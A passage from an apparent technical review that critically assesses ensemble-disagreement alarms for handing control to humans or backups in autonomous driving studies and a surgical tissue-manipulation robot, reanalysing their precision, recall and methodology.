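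The first paper in the series, *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), tested a simulated truck on a motorway. For each action, the controller divides the standard deviation of the ensemble's ten values by their mean, and it rules out the action if this ratio exceeds 0.02, about twice its usual level. The truck takes the best remaining action, or brakes hard if none remains. In one constructed scene, a car had stopped in the truck's lane, and the ratio exceeded the limit as soon as the car came within the 200-metre sensor range. In another, a car was approaching from behind at 55 metres per second, and disagreement ruled out a lane change until the car had passed. In both scenes, the ensemble's preferred action would have caused a collision. These scenes, chosen by the researchers, demonstrate the method but can't give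 a collision rate.

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, measured collision rates. They set the alarm threshold at 0.2 because the ratio for the chosen action stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases in familiar traffic. The fully trained ensemble occasionally collided in 100 test runs in familiar traffic. The backup prevented all of these collisions, though zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. When the researchers raised the crossing cars' target speeds from the 8 to 12 m/s used in training to as much as 20 m/s, the backup prevented most collisions, and the alarm sounded in more runs as the cars got faster. Some of the benefit may come from harder braking, since the backup could brake at up to 10 m/s², twice the limit on the ensemble's own actions.

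In the 2021 study, the most informative of the three, a truck had to cross a busy road where buildings or other objects hid some of the traffic. Each ensemble member now estimated a range of possible rewards, so the researchers could set separate thresholds for disagreement and for noise, such as the chance that a hidden car will appear. When either threshold was exceeded, the backup stopped the truck before the junction. If it was too late to stop there, the truck followed the ensemble's choice, so a late warning had no effect. The results below are for familiar traffic, averaged over five trained ensembles with 1,000 test runs each.

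| Alarms in use | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Noise, threshold 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Noise, threshold 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Noise, threshold 1.5, and disagreement, threshold 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Adding the disagreement alarm removed the remaining collisions, about 15 in 5,000 runs (0.3%), and lengthened the average crossing by only 1.7 seconds. Getting the same result from a stricter noise threshold took another 24 seconds. The alarm's success is indirect evidence that disagreement came before those collisions, because an alarm that sounded rarely and at random would have missed most of them. The direct evidence is weaker, consisting of one collision in familiar traffic, plotted in the 2020 intersection study, in which disagreement rose well before the impact.

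To test the truck in unfamiliar traffic, Hoel and colleagues raised the crossing cars' top speed from 15 to 25 metres per second. They started the truck near the junction with a clear view, so that hidden cars would not affect the result. Without a disagreement threshold, collisions rose significantly with speed. A strict threshold reduced them to "almost zero", but the truck more often failed to cross within the 100-second limit. The paper shows both effects as curves without exact figures. It does not separate needless waits from waits for a gap that never came, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

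Hoel and colleagues made the other cars in this simulator ignore the truck, even when it pulled out in front of them, to get more collisions and clearer differences between methods. Real drivers would often brake, so the collision rates and the number of collisions the backup prevents should both be lower on a real road. The backup is to stop, which is unusually safe at a junction with a stop line but would be a worse choice in the middle lane of a motorway.

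### Slower when the networks disagree

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used disagreement to slow a vehicle down, without a threshold or a handoff. Their networks take a camera image and a series of planned commands and estimate the probability of a collision. Each network trained on its own random resample of the data (*bootstrapping*), and dropout added more variety. The planner then uses a pessimistic estimate:

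collision probability = L(mean + λ × standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the networks' raw outputs. L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and λ sets how cautious the vehicle is. With a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2, the estimated collision probability is 12% if λ is 0 and 50% if λ is 1. The planner multiplies this probability by the square of the speed to get the collision penalty, so high disagreement penalizes fast plans much more than slow ones.

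A simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) used 50 networks to learn to fly around a cylinder in this way. During training, it collided at lower speeds than one that ignored disagreement, but it took longer to learn. With a large λ, it never reached the target speed.

Kahn and colleagues then replaced the standard deviation with a constant to test whether the networks' disagreement mattered or whether any extra caution would have worked as well. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the quadrotor no safer and made it fly worse. A constant of 100 made it much safer but far too slow. These results are good evidence that disagreement was higher where caution was needed, although the paper does not compare disagreement before crashes with disagreement at other times. The Hoel studies did not include this control.

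The hardware results are less clear. A real quadrotor with five networks had substantially fewer collisions over five repeats, especially at higher speeds, but it was slower to approach its target of 1.6 metres per second. Some of the recorded collisions were cases where a human pilot took over because a crash looked imminent. A one-tenth-scale car was allowed to crash at full speed, and switches on its bumper recorded each impact. It had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second when it took disagreement into account, but with only two training runs per setting, the difference could easily be chance. After training, both versions of the car avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs, so any benefit was in less violent crashes during training. The experiment did not test a fully trained car in a new environment.

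### What newer tests add

In *closed-loop* tests, the vehicle's actions affect what happens next, as they do on a road. Two recent closed-loop tests support the claim that uncertainty is higher around failures, though neither used separately trained networks. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* found far more failures in its most uncertain episodes than in its least uncertain ones. It also fitted a simple curve that converts uncertainty into a probability of failure. On 10,000 new maps, predicted and observed failure rates differed by an average of 1.4 percentage points, a small gap but larger than the 1.01% failure rate in the least uncertain tenth.

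*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 most uncertain moments in one full CARLA evaluation of a planner that generates many candidate paths. Other road users were involved in 83 of them. Seven included a collision, and nine more included other unsafe behaviour, such as cutting off traffic or stopping for no reason. An alarm that flagged these 100 moments would have had a precision of 7% for collisions, or 16% for unsafe driving in general. Its recall is unknown because the 100 moments exclude any collisions that happened at lower uncertainty.

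A better score may help more than a better threshold. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* found that the variance of path endpoints was barely better than chance as a predictor. It got much better predictions from the same five networks by counting how many planned a path that would hit another road user at the position that same network had predicted. For one of the two planners, the networks shared a single frozen perception system, so they would all have missed the same cars. Even separately trained networks may agree when a vehicle is hidden from view, as *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) points out.

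Acting on uncertainty can also impair driving far more than it did at Hoel's junctions. In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) replaced a planner's path with one of 20 conservative paths whenever uncertainty crossed a threshold. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to 99.7 out of 100, but the score for progress fell from 86.5 to 8.2. They judge such a fallback infeasible in practice because it would rely too much on human intervention. The uncertainty came from one planner's ratings of its own candidate paths, and the test scored four-second plans without driving them, so the result only suggests a possible risk for ensembles in closed-loop driving. The reported recall of 63% for failed scenes is hard to interpret because it assumes that 15.6% of scenes scored zero, which is impossible given the reported average score of 90.3 out of 100.

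*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), the closest successor to Hoel's work, tests five networks with randomized priors in closed loop at a simulated intersection. A safety filter corrects any action that would bring the car too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, and it is stricter when uncertainty is higher. In the table, violations are runs that ended in a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and frozen runs are runs in which the car made too little progress before time ran out.

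| Set-up | Violations, normal traffic | Frozen, normal traffic | Violations, dense left turn | Frozen, dense left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.1% | 0.1% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Fixed filter | 4.6% | 86.2% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| Filter adjusted by uncertainty | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

The adjusted filter roughly halved violations compared with no filter, and few cars froze. But the filter uses the positions of the other vehicles, and its fixed version had as few violations as the adjusted one in normal traffic and fewer than half as many in dense traffic. The uncertainty signal's contribution was to keep cars moving. The signal also mixes disagreement with noise in the expected outcomes, so it is unclear how much of it is disagreement.

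A looser filter alone could also explain the result. The adjustment loosens the filter whenever uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, which is nearly all the time, so a fixed filter with a looser setting might have done just as well. The study compares the adjusted filter with only one fixed setting. It lacks a control like the one Kahn and colleagues ran, which replaced disagreement with a range of constants.

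## Physical cars and human takeovers

On public roads, researchers can't let a car crash to find out whether an alarm was right, so most studies of physical cars measure other events. The largest used moments when Tesla's Autopilot stopped driving and a person took over. Others used departures from a human's steering, or obstacles that existed only in software. One study let a one-sixteenth-scale car run off its track, but it estimated uncertainty with dropout rather than an ensemble. None of these studies measured how well ensemble disagreement predicts crashes of a full-size car.

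### Autopilot and a second network

In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) compared the steering of first-generation Autopilot with that of a network they had trained. They had 420 hours of recordings from 16 Teslas, with Autopilot controlling both steering and speed. The recordings contain 6,500 disengagements, in which either the driver took over or Autopilot gave up control.

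The second network receives about a second of video from a forward-facing camera and outputs a steering angle. It learned from periods in which Autopilot was keeping the car in its lane, with the steering angles from those periods as the correct answers. The disagreement score takes three steps:

1. Limit both steering angles to between −10 and 10 degrees, then divide them by 10.
2. Take the difference between the two results for each video frame.
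3. Add up the differences over one second, which is 30 frames.

An alarm sounds when the sum passes 10. A steady gap of 3.3 degrees for one second brings the sum to about 10 (30 × 0.33).

To score the alarm, Fridman and colleagues sampled windows evenly from disengagement periods, which run from five seconds before a disengagement to one second after it, and from other driving. At a threshold of 10, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 9.6%, the lowest they found. They report this as 90.4% accuracy, which is a balanced accuracy, but in the abstract they present it as the share of disengagements predicted. They also write in the abstract that human annotators had labelled these disengagements as challenging, whereas in the methods section they count all 6,500.

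Precision in ordinary driving would be much lower than 90%. The disengagement periods total about 10.8 hours, or 2.6% of the recordings. If the miss and false-alarm rates were both 9.6%, about 20% of alarms would fall in a disengagement period. Each hour would have about 340 one-second false alarms, though many would probably come in clusters.

The driver's steering may also explain part of the accuracy. A driver who overrides Autopilot by turning the wheel changes the car's steering angle, which can widen the gap between that angle and the second network's output just before Autopilot disengages. The final second of each disengagement period comes after the handover, when a person is steering. An alarm that responds to the driver's steering is detecting a takeover that has already begun rather than predicting it.

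More recent data suggest that this is a serious concern. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,793 switches from assisted to manual driving in 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people. Its models detected the start of a switch largely from the driver's own inputs. When the researchers withheld those inputs and ended each window before the override began, every model scored close to the base rate. These models were trained to predict switches and did not measure disagreement, so comparing a second steering network with the first might still help predict them. Rescoring the Autopilot data using only windows that end before the driver touches the wheel could test this.

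Fridman and colleagues also installed the system in a Tesla Model S, where it took less than 200 milliseconds from camera image to screen. They report that it warned the driver of difficult situations several times during an evening rush hour, but they do not give the number of false alarms or missed takeovers on that drive.

### Two systems with different designs

Autopilot and the second network form a two-member ensemble. The variance of two outputs is (a₁ − a₂)² / 4, so the gap between the steering angles contains the same information as V. This ensemble is unusual because different teams built its members, which makes them less likely to fail on the same inputs than networks with the same design and training data. The comparison needs only the steering output, so it also works when one system is a commercial product whose internals are secret.

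However, systems with different designs can disagree for harmless reasons, such as how closely they follow the inside of a bend. If the second network is the worse driver, its mistakes will cause many of the alarms, rather than Autopilot's. The second network also wasn't fully independent, because it had learned from Autopilot's steering. If Autopilot regularly drifted towards a certain kind of lane marking, the network may have learned to do the same.

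The paper's other experiment, on image classification, shows how many errors disagreement can miss even when the two classifiers have different designs. The correct labels were known, so Fridman and colleagues could calculate precision and recall. The two classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, disagreed on 23% of 50,000 images. Disagreement detected ResNet's errors with 62% precision and 58% recall. For the other 42% of ResNet's errors, both classifiers gave the same wrong label. They had trained on the same images, so a pair with separate training data might detect errors better.

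### What a takeover measures

Fridman and colleagues treat every disengagement as a situation that a person handled better, which is too broad a definition of failure. The 6,500 disengagements work out at about one every four minutes, too often for each to have prevented a crash. Drivers also take over to leave a motorway, to pass a slow lorry or because they feel uneasy. When Waymo replayed its own disengagements, as described earlier, fewer than one in 1,000 produced a simulated contact.

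Judging alarms by whether the driver took over can also make them look worse than they are. Suppose the networks disagree because the car is drifting towards a barrier while the driver is looking at a phone. If the car happens to recover without a takeover, the alarm counts as false, even though an inattentive driver needs the warning most.

Even so, a takeover is some evidence that the situation on the road looked threatening. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined 1,887 episodes in which an assisted car was closing in on the vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended in a disengagement. Disengagement was more likely with greater "excess looming", a measure based on how quickly the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's view. The link held when comparing episodes from the same drive.

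### A threshold learned from interventions

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) used human takeovers to choose the disagreement threshold, which Menda and colleagues had not given a way to set. A person watches the ensemble drive, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, steers back to safety and returns control. The networks then train on these recoveries as well as on the original demonstrations.

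Each time the person intervenes, the system records the ensemble's disagreement, which Kelly and colleagues call doubt. The networks output a steering angle and a speed, so the score combines two variances:

doubt = √(V_steering² + V_speed²)

The threshold is the average doubt over the last quarter of the interventions, when the networks are closest to their final form. After 40 interventions, for example, it would be the average of the last ten values. If the values are spread evenly around their average, an alarm at this threshold would have missed about half of the interventions.

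Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold in simulation, on a two-lane road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres. Instead of images, the networks received the car's position, heading and speed, and its distances to the lane edges and the nearest obstacles. The researchers started the car in states with doubt below or above the threshold, then let the trained networks drive.

| Starting doubt | Collisions | Road departures | Average time off the road |
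|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | One per 1,650 m | One per 1,650 m | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | One per 133 m | One per 83 m | 3.7 s |

Collisions were 12 times as frequent after a high-doubt start, and road departures 20 times as frequent. These are real failures within the simulator, and unlike in the Udacity study, the networks were driving the car that failed. Kelly and colleagues do not report how many runs ended in failure, so the threshold's recall and precision are unknown. The identical rates in the first row may mean that there were very few failures.

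The choice of starting positions may exaggerate the contrast. The stated range was 12 metres wide and the road was 6, so about half the range lay off the road. Doubt should be high there because the human driver rarely went there, and a car that starts on the verge is already in danger. Kelly and colleagues limited the starting speeds and headings to avoid unrealistically dangerous states, but checking whether the car was on the road might have separated many of the same cases.

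The hardware tests used a full-size MG car on a real test area, with a simulated road and obstacles. Over five obstacle layouts, networks trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and no road departures. Networks trained by plain imitation had one collision and six departures, and those trained with an older method, DAgger, had one collision and one departure. These counts compare training methods and do not test the alarm. Kelly and colleagues caution that there was too little driving for firm statistical conclusions.

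To test the threshold with networks trained on the MG, the researchers mapped uncertainty across the area around the car and checked whether the high-uncertainty points were off the road or inside an obstacle. Across 40 random layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best possible one on every measure they examined. This check only approximates failure, because a car can be in free space and still be unable to avoid a collision. They left handoffs triggered by the threshold for future work.

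### Learning to predict departures from a human driver

With enough recorded mistakes, one can train a network to predict failures directly. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, did this with about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland. They split the data into three equal parts and used the first to train a driving model to output steering and speed, the second to train a failure predictor for that model, and the third to test both. The predictor needed its own training data because a driving model makes unusually few mistakes on the data it was trained on, so a predictor trained on the same data would have seen too few failures.

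The failure predictor predicts failures up to two seconds ahead. The model fails if its steering angle or speed differs from the human driver's by more than a set amount at any point in that period. In the test, the person takes over in the scenes that the predictor rates as most hazardous. Hecker and colleagues compare this with switching to manual driving at regular intervals for the same total time, and report the "safety gain" as a percentage.

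They do not define that percentage, but the figures make sense if safety means the amount of driving per remaining failure. The percentage can't be the increase in the number of failures avoided, because the largest gain, 350% at 40% manual driving, would then mean avoiding more failures than there were. If safety does mean driving per remaining failure, the gains convert to the following recall figures.

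| What counts as a failure | 10% manual driving | 25% manual driving | 40% manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees or 2 km/h | 16% | 37% | 56% |
| 7 degrees or 3 km/h | 27% | 54% | 72% |
| 10 degrees or 5 km/h | 41% | 70% | 87% |

Regular switching would catch 10%, 25% and 40% of failures, so the predictor helps most with large errors. One reason may be that the driving model's average steering error was 3.7 degrees, not far below the strictest limit. Hecker and colleagues suggest that noise in the recorded human steering matters too much at such a tight limit.

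The predictor also did much better than Monte Carlo dropout on the same driving model. The comparison did not include an ensemble. The predictor needs a large set of recorded mistakes and has to be retrained for each driving model.

All of these failures are differences from recorded human driving, and the driving model never controlled the car. Many of them occurred at intersections, partly because the model had no information about where the driver was going. If the driver turns left and the model would have gone straight, the steering angles differ by far more than 10 degrees, yet both choices may be safe. An alarm at that intersection would count as correct even if there was no danger.

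### From the simulator to a physical car

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) could let a physical car fail because it was a 1:16 scale model with a top speed of 5 km/h. It drove on an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, which they also copied into a simulator. They trained each of three network designs, including DAVE-2, once on simulated images and once on images from the physical car. All six networks first drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

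The researchers then altered the camera images as the cars drove. They added noise, blur or fog, changed the brightness, or used adversarial patterns, which are small changes designed to make a network steer the wrong way. They ran 642 single laps, half in the simulator and half on the physical track, and scored how badly each lap went.

Just under 60% of the tests had equally severe outcomes in the simulator and on the physical car. For ordinary image distortions, the outcome was worse on the physical car in 27% of tests and worse in the simulator in 15%. The car left the track and could not recover in 152 of 285 laps in the simulator and 191 of 285 on the physical track. The difference was reversed for adversarial patterns, which were never more harmful on the physical car than in the simulator.

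In normal laps, the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the two settings, but the cars followed different paths. Comparing only the steering angles would therefore have made the simulator seem a better substitute than it was.

The researchers measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and found it was higher on the physical car than in the simulator. Among the three network designs, the difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch. An engineer who set an alarm threshold in the simulator could therefore expect more false alarms on the physical car, with the size of the increase depending on the network.

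Uncertainty in simulation helped predict physical failures. Stocco and colleagues took 86 altered laps that the simulated cars had completed successfully, flagged those with uncertainty above the median, and checked which of the 86 failed on the physical track.

| Network design | Physical failures | Failures flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 16 | 14 | 4 | 78% |
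| Chauffeur | 8 | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Epoch | 1 | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| All | 25 | 21 | 21 | 50% |

Recall was 84% overall, and the false-alarm rate was 34%. Flagging half of the laps at random would have caught about half of the failures, so the signal was useful, although most of the evidence comes from DAVE-2. Stocco and colleagues say that the method missed only 5% of the severe failures, in which the car left the track for good. That figure is the 4 missed failures divided by all 86 laps, but the method missed 19% of the 21 severe failures.

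These failures happened on a physical car, but the uncertainty score was an average over a simulated lap, and a different network drove the physical car. The result shows that high uncertainty in a simulator can identify conditions worth testing on a physical car, but not that uncertainty on the physical car rises early enough for a human to take over.

Some failures do not even carry over from one simulator to another. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same driving model on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car left its lane in Donkey and BeamNG but not in Udacity. In a larger test with three driving models, they searched for roads that caused failures in one simulator, then repeated a sample of those drives five times in each of the other two. Only 47% of the failures recurred every time.

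MultiSim searches for roads that cause failures in two simulators at once. On average, 70% of the failures it found recurred in the third simulator. Part of that improvement may come from an easier test, since only one simulator was left to confirm each failure. The choice of simulators also mattered a lot. When the search used BeamNG and Donkey, about 98% of failures recurred for two of the driving models, but only 26% did for the third model.

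This complicates the lane-keeping results of Grewal and colleagues, which all came from Udacity. Sorokin and colleagues found that Udacity's car could not steer as sharply as the other two, and suggest that this may explain its many simulator-specific failures. If a car runs wide because it can't turn tightly enough, every network in an ensemble may have output a sensible steering angle. Their agreement would then count as a missed failure, even though the simulated car was at fault. The 47% figure does not apply directly to the earlier study, where bad weather and faulty networks, rather than difficult roads, caused the failures. MultiSim did not measure uncertainty, so how well a disagreement alarm transfers between simulators remains untested.

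### Requests for remote help

Robotaxi companies are in the best position to measure alarms on physical cars, because their vehicles already ask people for help. No operator appears to have published the precision or recall of those requests in 2025 or 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven US companies it covers (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Without the number of requests, outsiders can't calculate precision.

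Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If all the cars were in service and each assistant helped one car at a time, the average car could receive at most about 1.4 minutes of help per hour. An alarm with as many false positives as the one in the Autopilot study would overwhelm the assistants.

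Remote assistants usually give guidance while the car controls its own steering and brakes, so most requests are not full handoffs. The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. However, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A well-timed request for help can therefore still end in a failure, which precision and recall for the request alone would not reveal.

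## Soft-tissue manipulation with a surgical robot

Thompson and colleagues tested a five-network ensemble on a surgical robot that manipulated raw chicken and bovine tissue, so they could let the robot fail. It could not complete 21 of the 40 manipulations on its own. An alarm based on the networks' disagreement about position caught 19 of these 21 failures and sounded falsely four times. The alarm used the change in variance between the networks over the robot's first movement. The variance itself barely separated successful runs from failed ones. These are real failures of a physical task, although "failure" means that the tissue did not reach the intended shape, not that it tore.

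### Five networks trained on a simulated box

The controller is DeformerNet, a network that moves soft objects into a chosen shape. It takes two point clouds (sets of 3D points on a surface), one of the tissue's current shape and one of the goal, plus the point where the gripper holds the tissue. It outputs a change in the gripper's position and a rotation. The robot makes this movement, a depth camera records the new shape, and the cycle repeats until the next movement would be tiny.

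In *DeformerNet*, Thach, Cho and colleagues (2023) trained a network entirely in simulation. A simulated gripper pulled soft objects at random, and the network learned to infer the gripper's movement from an object's shape before and after. Thompson and colleagues used 11,566 of these examples, all of a soft box, to train five copies of the network from different random starting weights. They ran the ensemble on a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a common surgical robot, without any training on real tissue. To set each goal, a person moved the tissue by remote control, recorded its shape and put it back.

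The ensemble succeeded in all 20 trials on chicken when the grasp point was good and the goal was simple. It succeeded in only one of 15 harder trials. In these, the gripper held the tissue in a poor place, the tissue had an unusual shape, or the goal required a fold, where the robot has to lift an edge and lay it down elsewhere.

A version with Monte Carlo dropout failed all ten of its trials under the easy conditions, so the remaining experiments used only the ensemble. Thompson and colleagues state in the abstract that ensembles give a stronger signal of failure than dropout, but these trials show only that dropout made the controller fail. The researchers switched off between 25% and 75% of the neurons in the last layer, compared with 5% in the best dropout version of the lane-keeping study. A lower dropout rate might have left a working controller whose variance they could have tested.

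### Disagreement about a movement

The position score is the variance from the steering example, extended to three dimensions:

V_position = [‖p₁ − p̄‖² + … + ‖p₅ − p̄‖²] / 5

Here pᵢ is the change in position that network i outputs, p̄ is the average of the five, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The rotation score is the average angle between each network's rotation and the ensemble's:

V_rotation = [angle(R₁, R̄) + … + angle(R₅, R̄)] / 5

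angle(Rᵢ, R̄) = arccos[(Tr(RᵢᵀR̄) − 1) / 2]

Each Rᵢ is network i's 3 × 3 rotation matrix, and R̄ is the rotation matrix closest to the entry-by-entry average of the five. Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The transpose, ᵀ, reverses a rotation, so RᵢᵀR̄ is the rotation from Rᵢ to R̄. Thompson and colleagues call this score a variance, although it does not square the angles.

The paper's formula lacks the transpose. Without it, five networks that all output the same 30-degree turn would score 60 degrees instead of 0. This is probably a misprint, but if the code contained the same error, the rotation score would mostly measure how large a turn the networks output. The threshold gives some reason to wonder whether it did. If the angles are in radians, the threshold corresponds to a fall of about 28 degrees in a single step. With the correct formula, the networks must have started at least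 that far from their average, even in runs that went well.

The alarm compares each score before and after the first movement:

u = V after the first movement − V before it

Disagreement usually fell over this step, and it fell further in successful runs. The alarm therefore sounds when disagreement has not fallen far enough, meaning that u is above −0.310 for position or −0.487 for rotation. Because the score needs two predictions, the alarm can't sound until the robot has moved the tissue once, so it can't prevent a tear caused by that first movement. Thach and colleagues found that DeformerNet needed only two or three movements on average on physical objects, so the first may be a large part of the task.

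### Why the change may work better than the level

Thompson and colleagues collected 30 trials and compared the scores of successful and failed runs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how different two distributions are, starting at 0 for identical ones and with no upper limit:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

| Score | KL divergence, raw variance | KL divergence, change over the first movement |
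|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.357 | 3.107 |
| Rotation | 0.507 | 4.078 |

For two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is d²/2, where d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. By this formula, failed and successful runs would be 0.8 standard deviations apart in raw position variance and 2.5 apart in the change in variance, giving AUROCs of about 0.73 and 0.96. These conversions are rough, because the real scores may not follow bell curves and 30 trials are few for estimating a distribution.

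The comparison also favours the change because the raw variances came from whole runs, while the changes came only from the first step. Timing could therefore explain part of the gap. Comparing the change with the raw variance immediately after the first movement would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of using the change.

Still, there is good reason to expect the level to be a poor guide for this controller. DeformerNet learned to output the whole movement remaining between the current shape and the goal. If the networks' errors grow with the length of that movement, their variance will depend heavily on how far the tissue still has to move.

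Suppose the tissue has to move 20 millimetres, and the five networks output 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, which gives a variance of 2. If the first movement works and 4 millimetres remain, the same percentage errors give a variance of 0.08. If the grip is bad and 16 millimetres remain, the variance is 1.28. Variance that stays high after the first movement shows that something has gone wrong, while at the start it shows only that the tissue has far to move.

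If this explanation is right, though, the alarm may be measuring progress more than uncertainty. A single network could measure progress by comparing the length of its suggested movement before and after the first step. Another option is to measure directly how much closer the tissue is to its goal. If either method worked as well as the ensemble, the other four networks would be unnecessary. Thompson and colleagues do not report comparing the ensemble with either method.

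The rule also breaks down when the position variance starts below 0.310. Variance can't be negative, so in those runs it can't fall by 0.310. Taken literally, the rule raises an alarm in all of them, even when the networks agree closely from the start and the task is easy.

Other studies also monitor changes in uncertainty, but look for a rise. In *RE-MOVE* (2023), a mobile robot asks a person for advice when an algorithm detects a significant increase in its ensemble's uncertainty. *LM-X* (2026), a robot model with its own uncertainty estimate, uses the level of uncertainty to find actions with large errors and the step-to-step change to give early warning of failure. In one example, the change returns to normal after a successful grasp while the level is still high, so an alarm with a threshold on the level could have kept sounding. *LM-X* also tracks progress separately from uncertainty.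 Doing the same with the surgical robot would help to settle what its alarm measures.

The level of disagreement can be informative when the scene looks unusual. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) set an alarm threshold on the spread of outputs from an ensemble that inserts a needle in a surgical simulator. Their networks output only the next eight steps, so the spread should depend less on how much of the task remains. The spread rose clearly when the researchers moved the camera to a poor angle. But when the needle fell at step 8 of a run, the alarm came only at step 30, perhaps because the robot arm or the practice tissue mostly hid the needle. The alarm used the highest score from 12 repeats, so a single run might have triggered it even later or not at all. Empleo and colleagues show these results as curves and do not count true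 and false alarms.

### The 40 trials

Thompson and colleagues used the 30 earlier trials to set their thresholds, then ran 20 new trials on chicken tissue and 20 on bovine tissue. The table combines the results for both tissues. In the last row, the alarm sounds if either score crosses its threshold.

| Alarm | True alarms | Missed failures | False alarms | Correct silences | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
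|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 83% | 90% | 21% |
| Rotation | 19 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 70% | 90% | 42% |
| Either | 20 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 69% | 95% | 47% |

The rotation score had the higher KL divergence in the earlier trials but raised twice as many false alarms in the new ones. KL divergence computed from 30 trials was evidently not a reliable way to choose between the two scores.

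Twenty-one failures are also too few to estimate recall precisely. The 95% interval for catching 19 of 21 failures is about 71% to 97% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The alarm would miss more than one failure in four at the bottom of that range and about one in 33 at the top. The interval for the position alarm's precision is 63% to 93%. Estimating a recall of 90% to within five percentage points either way would take about 140 failures. These intervals are optimistic because they treat the trials as a random sample of the situations a surgical robot would face.

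Which alarm is best depends on the cost of interrupting a surgeon. Thompson and colleagues count a false alarm as harmful if it distracts the person and so causes a failure somewhere else, perhaps with another patient. If that happens after a share q of false alarms, the expected number of failures over the 40 trials is:

failures = missed failures + q × false alarms

The position alarm leads to 2 + 4q failures and the combined alarm to 1 + 9q, where q is the fraction of false alarms that cause a failure elsewhere. The combined alarm is therefore better if q is below 0.2. But it missed only one fewer failure than the position alarm, so the data hardly support choosing one over the other.

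When a person finished every flagged task, failures fell from 52.5% (21 of 40) to 5% (2 of 40) with either the position or the rotation alarm. Thompson and colleagues call this a 47.5% improvement, meaning percentage points; the success rate doubled from 47.5% to 95%. With the position alarm, the person completed 23 of the 38 successful tasks and the robot completed 15. Handing over every task would presumably have cut failures to zero, so a high success rate alone does not show that an alarm is good.

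A fairer comparison is with 23 handoffs chosen at random, which would leave failures in about nine of the 40 trials on average, or 22%. The alarm therefore triggered handoffs in the right trials far more often than chance would. The paper also states that the position alarm allowed autonomous operation in about 79% of trials, but this counts only the trials in which the robot could have succeeded (15 of 19). Of all 40 trials, the robot worked without a handoff in 17, or 43%.

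All these counts depend on knowing what the robot would have done without help. Thompson and colleagues appear to have found out by letting it finish. Their photographs include a two-arm run that, like the flagged one-arm run mentioned earlier, continued without help and failed. They also report the unaided robot's failure rate for all 40 trials, and the robot's failures total 21 in the counts for each of the three alarms, as expected if each trial had one recorded unaided outcome.

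It is less clear how a single trial could include both a human rescue and an outcome without help. The researchers may have reset the tissue and run the task again, but then the two runs would not have started from exactly the same state.

### Failures that the researchers set up

The high failure rate came largely from the choice of tasks. The ensemble failed in none of the 20 trials under easy conditions and in 14 of the 15 with awkward grasps, folds or odd shapes, so most of the 21 later failures probably came from similar set-ups. This choice of tasks favours a disagreement alarm, because the unfamiliar cases are nearly the same as the failures.

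In those 35 preliminary trials, an alarm that recognised awkward set-ups perfectly would have caught all 14 failures with one false alarm, a precision of 93%. The same kind of alarm reached only 43% precision on the block-sorting arm described earlier, which coped with more than half of its changed set-ups. The surgical trials would have been a harder test if they had included more unfamiliar set-ups that the robot could manage and more familiar ones in which it failed.

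All 40 trials used real tissue that was absent from the training data, yet the position alarm did not go off in 15 of the 19 successful runs, so it was responding to more than the presence of real tissue.

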